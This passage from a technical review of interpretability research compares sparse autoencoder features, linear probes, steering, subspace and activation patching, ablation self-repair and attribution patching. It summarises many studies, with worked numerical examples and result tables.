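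1 − 10^(−4.3s)

of all occurrences, because the scale spans 4.3 powers of ten. For s = 0.07 this is 50%, and for s = 0.09 it is 59%. Rare concepts add so little that missing them hardly affects the score. Harmful requests may well be rare in the text on which researchers train SAEs, which would make missing or imprecise features more likely.

In a simpler version where all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. The true directions could therefore be found, but these three designs had learned other dictionaries that also reconstructed the activations moderately well.

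Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with parts fixed at random values. In one variant, the dictionary directions were random and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights were random, so that each feature responded to a random direction, and training could adjust only its threshold and its decoder direction. They then looked for the single feature that best predicted a concept such as a person's profession or the language of a text:

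| SAE | Accuracy of the best single feature |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.70 |
| Random dictionary directions | 0.70 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.65 |
| Guessing | 0.50 |

With 73,728 features to choose from, some will track a broad concept by chance, so finding one is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept. The paper's main comparison, 0.69 against 0.72, is less informative if it refers to the mildest variant, in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point.

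These experiments make the second and third DeepMind explanations more plausible, but they do not exclude the first, that harmful intent is not a simple function of the model's concepts. A larger benchmark shows that dictionary features can be poor detectors even when the first explanation does not apply. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the concepts. Every concept was a single direction, the kind of unit an SAE is supposed to find, yet SAEs still did poorly in probing, and none of the designs performed perfectly.

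Improving the reconstruction may not help SAE features detect concepts much either. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a language model's activations. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. When they removed the direction before training and restored it afterwards, this error fell by about a third, and the most important features became far more reproducible between training runs. But the average accuracy of 20-feature probes across four tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

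### New combinations of familiar concepts

Linear probes also have a weakness that the test on harmful intent did not expose. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when concepts from a probe's training data appear in new combinations. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the concepts' directions overlap, and a probe may rely on that overlap.

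A small example shows how. Suppose that three concepts have these directions in a two-dimensional activation space:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−0.8, −0.6)

Two concepts are present at a time, each with strength 1, and the activation is their sum. A researcher trains a probe for A on the combinations A + B and B + C. The linear rule that separates these two by the widest margin is "A is present if 3x + y > 1":

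| Combination | Activation | 3x + y | Prediction | A present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B (training) | (1, 1) | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| B + C (training) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −2 | No | No |
| A + C (new) | (0.2, −0.6) | 0 | No | Yes |

In the training data, A is present exactly when C is absent, so the probe uses both the presence of A and the absence of C, and fails when A and C occur together. The rule "x > 0" would have worked for all three combinations, but nothing in the training data favours it. With many more concepts than dimensions, there may be no linear rule that works for every combination.

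Someone who knows the three directions can avoid the mistake, because A and C are the only pair that can produce (0.2, −0.6) with positive strengths. Sparse coding automates this reasoning. It keeps the directions fixed and, for each activation, searches for the strengths that minimise the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. An SAE's encoder instead estimates the strengths in one step.

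In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that both linear probes and SAEs failed on new combinations of concepts. Sparse coding with the true directions classified about 97% of the new cases correctly, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations contained enough information. They then kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with sparse coding. This barely helped, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. The result again suggests that the problem is imprecise or missing features, not the idea that concepts are sparse.

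A classical method that learns its dictionary together with the search did better than linear probes with up to 500 concepts, scoring about 92% against their 83% on new combinations of concepts. With several thousand concepts, it no longer learned good directions and did worse than the probes. On eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 2B, the classical method averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. Those datasets do not test new combinations, so they don't show how much the probes' weakness on them matters in language models. In detecting harmful intent, at least, the linear probe generalised almost perfectly.

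### Results that favour dictionary features

Some comparisons on practical tasks have favored dictionary features. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on ordinary activations when computing power was limited. When there is computing power to spare, it recommends prompting the model about the monitoring task before applying a probe.

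Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that detects personal information for Rakuten's AI agents. The researchers trained their probes on synthetic data, and those based on SAE features generalised to real data much better than the others. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Bricken and colleagues had found the opposite for bioweapons, where features were at their best on synthetic prompts and slightly worse than ordinary activations on human-written ones. The benefit seems to depend on the task, and Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that SAE probes did better on only a minority of datasets.

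*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern concepts that researchers had already chosen. Nobody can train a supervised probe for a concept they have not thought of, such as the question marks in the DeepMind dataset. Nanda also considers generating hypotheses the most convincing use of SAEs. SAEs used this way should be compared with other methods of finding unexpected patterns. In the discussion with Marks, a co-author of the DeepMind study compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and said it was unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that take fewer resources, including some that need no access to a model's activations.

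## Dictionary features whose label does not match their effect

A dictionary feature can detect a topic reliably and still fail to make the model write about that topic when researchers amplify it. The SAE's encoder determines when the feature is active, while the feature's direction determines what changes when someone edits it. Labels usually describe only when the feature is active, because researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. Neuronpedia publishes such labels for many open SAEs.

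To test a label, researchers change the feature's strength and look at the output. If f is the feature's current strength and d its direction, clamping the feature to a value α changes the activation to

x′ = x + (α − f)d

Ablating a feature sets its activation to zero. The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction, whatever its activation. The effect of either intervention depends on what later layers do with that direction, and the texts used to label the feature contain no information about that.

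### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested features on both detection and steering. It took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, a language model wrote texts that contained each concept and misleading texts that used a related word in another sense. For steering, the Gemma model answered ten instructions while its activations were shifted along the concept's direction. Five answers were used to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure success. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

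| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An AUROC of 0.695 suggests that many labels don't even accurately describe what activates the feature. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which often describe single tokens and miss broader concepts. When they instead used labelled examples to choose the dictionary feature that best detected each concept, detection AUROC rose to 0.917 but steering became slightly worse, so inaccurate labels can't be the only cause of poor steering. The gap between detection and steering is even larger for the linear probe,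 so it isn't specific to dictionaries.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction favours most according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked token from the list becomes.

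One feature in an early layer was most active on the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a text after "primary". A feature in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately made the model mention hair in fluent sentences. Of 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models, few scored high on both. High input scores typically occurred in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third.

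Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test on the larger Gemma model:

| Features tested | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only those with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement compares the last row with the first. Within the new experiment, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain came before any filtering, perhaps from the different judge or sample of instructions. The filter also discards the concepts that belong to the rejected features, so the new average covers fewer concepts than AxBench's scores for other methods.

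The reply weakens the claim that SAE features are useless for steering, but it concedes that a feature's label can conflict with its effect. In Arad and colleagues' main experiment, even a lenient threshold of 0.01 rejected about 60% of the features. Selecting features this way requires intervening on each one first, and the result of that intervention, rather than the label, justifies the choice.

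A newer study suggests that better labels can remove part of the conflict. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. A feature received a tag such as "baseball" if the share of tokens on which it was active predicted that tag well. Steering Gemma 2 9B with the best-matching features worked almost as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored about 0.6 in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The selection procedure included the output score, but leaving it out made little difference.

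Labels based only on activity can therefore predict a feature's effect. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, required each tag to occur at least 50 times, and tuned the steering strength separately for every match. Their success with common topics doesn't show that a typical label is reliable. When they tested 100 random features using the labels from Neuronpedia, the results were roughly as poor as in AxBench.

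### What discovery scores can identify

Researchers who study a behaviour often select features with a discovery score, which ranks features by how closely their activity is associated with that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores generally can't determine what an edit will do. In one of their examples, every activation has two equal coordinates, (h, h), and the model's output is the second. Both coordinates predict the output perfectly, but increasing the first has no effect, while increasing the second by 1 raises the output by 1. A model whose output was the first coordinate would produce the same activations and outputs on every normal input, so no score computed from these data could distinguish the two models.

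A gradient measures how a model's output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Guo and colleagues used it to estimate an edit's effect by multiplying the edit by the gradient and averaging over prompts, as attribution patching does. They compared this estimate with discovery scores and linear probes on four language models and eleven tasks, including naming capital cities and doing simple arithmetic.

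In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, but those point the same way:

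- **Largest effect.** In 28 combinations of model and task, they amplified each candidate feature by its maximum observed strength. The feature ranked first by the discovery score had the largest effect in 3 cases. The gradient estimate picked the right feature in 16.
- **Direction of the effect.** For ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe did so in 17 to 35%.
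- **Size of the effect.** For features chosen by their probe weights, the probe typically overestimated the effect of a small edit more than a hundredfold.

The probe read only the last token position, so it predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier positions. Guo and colleagues counted these predictions as wrong, so the probe's low success rate on direction doesn't mean that its predictions were usually reversed. When they amplified features by five times their maximum strength, the gradient estimate was off by more than half of the actual effect in most cases.

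Selecting more features doesn't reliably compensate for a poor ranking. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked features did not consistently improve steering with any of the selection methods it compared.

### One feature at several strengths

A feature may fit its label at one strength and not at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features that are active when small chat models answer questions about themselves. They labelled one feature in Qwen3-1.7B "AI self-disclaimer" because its top texts contained statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then asked the model eight questions, including "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each of five steering strengths:

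| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

When the feature was amplified to +500, the model often replaced its disclaimers with descriptions of itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", which we would not expect if the feature simply produced disclaimers. Part of this change occurred because steering damaged the model's output. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had normal word variety and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for degenerate text flagged none of the 96, because it looks for very short answers and for single words or characters repeated many times in a row.

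The clearest case comes from Gemma 2 2B, where suppressing a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of 36 answers. The label predicts this drop, but not that the model would also begin to speak as "we". It did so in every answer at this strength, compared with 6% of answers without steering. The text remained about as varied as before.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found a joint effect that the features' individual labels didn't suggest. They suppressed three Qwen features, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one did not damage recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three at the same strength, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless placeholders, such as "Vc. 100+" in a recipe for tomato soup. Random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount did this in only 6 of 2,400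 answers, and five other sets of three features never did. Those other sets still damaged the text, and more often caused ordinary repetition, so only the type of damage was specific to the original three.

It is unclear how common such cases are. A search through 50 Qwen features found no more that switched cleanly from one style to another. But Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths needed to change its style, so the search could hardly have found one.

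### Features that depend on the random seed

Researchers might want to know whether a feature would appear again if they retrained the SAE before asking whether its label matches its effect. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same pairing and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both.

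Only 42% of the features were shared, and in larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they can't all be noise. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in both runs.

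Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, because two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore ablated each feature and, separately, its closest match in another SAE. The experiments used vision encoders, networks that turn an image into one vector for each small patch. Let δ be the change in the encoder's output after ablating the first feature and δ′ the change after ablating its match. The match passed if

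‖δ′ − δ‖² ≤ 0.25 ‖δ‖²

summed over the test images. Depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the SAE, 12%, 41% or 70% of 2,560 pairs passed. None did when the second SAE had random decoder directions. Many trained features are therefore reproducible in their effects as well as their directions, but a similarity above 0.7 isn't enough to identify them. In the least stable setting, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold for both encoder and decoder failed.

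Missing features do not seem to be merely split among several others. When Li replaced the single match with a fitted combination of all the features in the second SAE, the number of successes in this setting rose only from 304 to 345. Only 8 to 58% of the sampled features had matches that passed in all four other SAEs. These numbers may differ for language models, but they are a reason to repeat an important ablation with a second SAE before attributing its effect to a feature of the network.

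### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that mismatches are to be expected from any method that decomposes a layer's activations without considering how the model uses them. The argument has three premises:

1. **Activations contain patterns that the model ignores.** They are computed from the input data and inherit patterns from it. If two input variables always lie on a complicated curve, their activations may too, even if the model treats the variables as independent.
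2. **The sparsest description need not be the one the model uses.** Suppose that a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will learn "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", because then only one feature has to be active at a time instead of two.
3. **Computation leaves by-products.** If ten neurons together approximate x², only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space carries the result to the next layer. An SAE has no way of knowing which one, and may divide the space into directions that look meaningful but have no separate role.

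The post concludes that such methods are likely to find features of the activations, which describe the activations' statistical structure, rather than features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a separate post, goes further and states that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations.

Commenters on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objected that researchers can test a feature by changing it and checking how the output changes. The authors agreed that this gives some evidence, but replied that it can't distinguish the model's own feature from another feature that points in nearly the same direction. They also argued that anyone who needs information about later computations to find the right features has conceded their point.

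Another objection was that a different breakdown can still be useful. On this view, the combined influence of "red square" and "red circle" should equal that of "red", so an SAE that finds the composite features hasn't misrepresented what the model does. The authors replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations without error. The commenter responded that people can understand "red square" but not a list of neuron values. This is a good defence of dictionaries as descriptions, but it requires giving up the claim that they recover the model's own units.

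One commenter thought that the examples were plausible but did not justify the title. The authors acknowledged that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may be". The examples show that a dictionary's features can differ from the model's, but not how often they do. Steering with Stack Exchange tags succeeded, which suggests that for common topics the two can be close enough for a feature's label to predict its effect.

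One remedy raised in the discussion was to analyse gradients instead of activations, which let a commenter recover the right direction in the x² example. Guo and colleagues later used gradient information to predict the effects of edits. The authors agreed that standard transcoders, another possible remedy, have similar problems to SAEs. A transcoder trained on a layer that only rotates the curve from the first premise could still divide it into segments that have no role in the model's computation.

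## Patching experiments that contradict each other

Changing a model's activations is the usual way to check whether the model uses the information a probe or dictionary feature detects. But interventions can contradict each other too. Patching a whole layer may have no effect while patching one direction inside it changes the answer. Removing a component that strongly supports the right answer may barely affect the output.

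### A direction that works where the whole layer does not

Ordinary activation patching replaces everything a component outputs. Subspace patching replaces only the part along chosen directions, which is useful if a component carries several properties at once. For a direction v of length one, a source activation s and a base activation x, the patched activation is

x′ = x + (v·s − v·x)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the direction plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Two coordinates are enough to see why. Suppose a layer's activation is (a, b). The coordinate a is 1 for one class of inputs and −1 for the other, but later layers ignore it. The output equals b, which is 0 on every input. A researcher now patches from a source with activation (1, 0) into a base with activation (−1, 0):

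| Patch | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only a | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only b | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two activations differ by √2 along the diagonal direction, so the last patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The activations differ only in a, but the patch also changes b. This changes the output, even though patching either coordinate alone would not. Makelov and colleagues call a causally disconnected and b dormant.

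An MLP layer's hidden activation can change in many directions without changing the layer's output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues found an example of such a contradiction in the task where GPT-2 must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the milk to" with "Mary". According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position signal in this MLP's hidden activation, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched each direction between prompts that listed the names in opposite orders, and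 measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names disappeared. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP: logit difference removed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: logit difference removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
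| DAS direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so there the "ignored part" is what three of the name-copying heads cannot read.)

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output by itself. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the effect, because the test prompts used new names and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so a successful patch does not require the MLP to have learned anything about the task.

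### Whether the illusion is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a direction the model really uses can also have a large part that the next layer ignores. Activations vary along whatever directions the earlier layers write to, and these can include dimensions that the next layer ignores.

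Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. Only the third entry carries x to the output, so patching it should count as genuine. But the output depends only on the activation's component along (0, 2, 1), and the third entry's direction, (0, 0, 1), has component (0, 0.4, 0.2) along that line. When they use this shorter vector in the patching formula, only 20% of the effect remains, so a genuine direction appears to fail the test.

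The 20% figure depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length one, which Wu and colleagues say in a footnote would make the loss even larger. Rescaling actually restores the full effect, because patching from x to x′ along (0, 2, 1)/√5 adds (x′ − x)(0, 0.4, 0.2) to the activation, which raises the output by exactly x′ − x. But (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, also passes the rescaled test. The output depends on a single direction, so removing the ignored part leaves both candidates pointing along it. With or without rescaling, the test cannot separate genuine from illusory directions in this network, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

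In this case, the two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching in the MLP flipped about 4% of answers and patching in the residual stream flipped 70%. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also note that a patch can remove half of the logit difference without mattering, for example by lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 is usually far from such a tie. The average logit difference was about 3.5, so the MLP patch removed roughly 1.6, which is a lot for one component in a task that several components share.

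Their criticism of a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is stronger. The experiment also produced directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return the source prompt's answer, so its success reveals little about how the model recalls facts.

Researchers still disagree about whether the MLP contains two position signals that normally cancel. The two-coordinate example can be described as such a pair, since patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by +1 and patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −1. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation implausible because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. Grant and colleagues also consider exactly balanced pathways unlikely in practical models, since they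 require weights that are multiples of each other or inputs confined to a few dimensions. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of cancellation as a discovery about the model's latent causal structure.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of a patch's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole patch. In the example above, the effects of +1 and −1 add up to 0, the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, so a larger effect does not show that a direction isolates a property more cleanly.

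They also calculate how large the excess can be. Let θ be the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that raises the output fastest. If that second direction is the same for all prompts, the best single direction has

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole patch, or 1.5 times for an angle of 60 degrees. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews, a DAS direction in the final layer's output had three times the effect of the whole activation. Standard DAS training keeps rewarding a patch for making the target answer more likely. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

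This also affects the successful example in the original paper. The residual-stream direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation, and the training objective may account for the excess. Makelov and colleagues recommended patching the residual stream because earlier components cannot bypass it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites this advice to defend its own patches, but its method also chooses subspaces for statistical independence rather than effect size. The second precaution matters more here, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects in the residual stream too.

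A patch can also link two directions that are each active in normal runs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a slightly more flexible version of DAS on a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". In Pythia-1B, they found a patch that made the subject's gender control the verb's number. It worked by connecting a direction that distinguishes genders to one that influences verbs.

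Sutter and colleagues found a similar patch for a more plausible rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, the patch switched the carried 1 in two-digit additions on and off. Deleting the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated. However, Sutter and colleagues could also use the carry information to change the sum by amounts other than 10, which suggests that training the patch had created the link between the carry and the answer.

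Wu and colleagues are therefore right that a direction is not spurious just because part of it has no effect on the output, but the newer results support the original warning. A successful subspace patch shows that a direction can control the output. Researchers need further evidence to claim that the model normally uses that direction, starting with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place.

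### Components that compensate for an ablation

Ablation can also contradict a direct measurement of what a component contributes. Researchers can measure a layer's direct effect, which is its contribution with everything else held fixed, by converting its output into logits. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes the response of later layers. The total effect is not necessarily larger than the direct effect, even though ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

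McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of the 32-layer language model Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated layers by replacing their outputs with those from other prompts. The direct effect was larger than the ablation effect for most prompts and layers, and the two were poorly correlated except in late layers. Early layers, however, had large ablation effects but almost no direct effect, because later layers depend on their output.

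The reason is the same as for GPT-2's backup heads: later layers respond to the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's answer. McGrath and colleagues describe two ways in which this can happen. Suppose that a layer normally adds u to the answer's logit and that one later layer also affects it:

| Later layer | Logit in a normal run | Logit after ablating the first layer |
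|---|---|---|
| Backup: adds u only if the first layer's contribution is missing | u + 0 = u | 0 + u = u |
| Eraser: subtracts whatever the first layer added | u − u = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In both rows, the direct effect is u and the ablation effect is zero, but only the backup repairs a loss caused by the ablation. The eraser had already cancelled the first layer's contribution before the ablation, so there was no loss to repair.

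Chinchilla shows both responses. Its late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lower it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70% of the loss. The response to ablating layer 23 was the most predictable, with the layer's direct effect explaining 92% of the variance. Almost all of that response came from MLPs lowering the logit less, and the usual name for this phenomenon, "self-repair", is misleading in such cases.

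Newer work tries to separate the two mechanisms. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair often occurs because suppression already present in the intact model weakens. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. As ten attention heads that retrieve information were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more and the suppression of copied words fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not make the backup heads contribute more.

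Researchers cannot correct ablation results by a fixed factor because the compensation by later components is too irregular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using text from the full training distribution. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

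Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation step, LayerNorm, and does not require any component to respond. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so if an ablation reduces that measure from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution to the logits grows by 11%.

The origin of backups is unclear. "Interpretability in the Wild", which first described backup heads, suggests that the cause may be dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and could teach it to keep spare components. But Chinchilla 7B also has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward redundancy.

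### Gradient estimates and exact patches

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Researchers run both prompts, compute the gradient of the output measure M with respect to each activation in the base run, and multiply it by the change that the patch would make:

estimate = ∇M(x)·(s − x)

The gradient estimate assumes that the slope at x stays the same up to the patched value s. Suppose M(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and the patch moves x from 0 to 3. The function is flat at 0, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. The true effect is ReLU(2) − ReLU(−1) = 2. In the opposite direction, from 3 to 0, the estimate is −3 and the true effect is −2.

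*When Attribution Patching Lies* analyses the error for smooth functions. If δ = s − x is the change and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describe how the slope changes, then

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

For M(x) = x² and a move from 1 to 3, the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4 and the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which accounts for the whole difference.

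Since most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, H has to describe the entire network after the patch. Some earlier corrections used only the curvature at the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

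Computing δᵀHδ takes one more backward pass through the network. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score, |δᵀHδ| / (2|estimate|). In GPT-2, exact patching ranked one head that detects repeated names 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, above the suggested flagging threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

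The paper also tests a version that divides the patch into five smaller steps and corrects each one. Here are some of its errors for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
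| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia, a single correction doubled the error, because the patch changed the activation too much for the approximation to hold. On factual prompts, most of the error remained even after five steps.

The correction also cannot help in the ReLU example, because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, but smaller steps do help. If the move from 0 to 3 is split into six steps of 0.5, the slope is 0 at the start of the first three steps (taking it as 0 at the kink) and 1 at the start of the last three. The estimate rises from 0 to 1.5, closer to the true value of 2.

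Estimates of patching effects can be accurate in one model but not in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared estimated and exact effects in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which control robots based on camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for instance by using synonyms or swapping "left" and "right", and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. The estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.946 in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is not statistically significant.

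For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave opposite signs. In exact patching, restoring the original activation lowered the error in the robot's predicted movement, while attribution patching predicted an increase. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the change may cross a threshold inside the model, much as x does in the ReLU example. But leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so these directions do not account for most of the disagreement.

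The two robot models differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters, and Wulff and Cangelosi ran exact patches only on selected layers. Still, their results are a good reason to check a sample of estimates against exact patches in each new model.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

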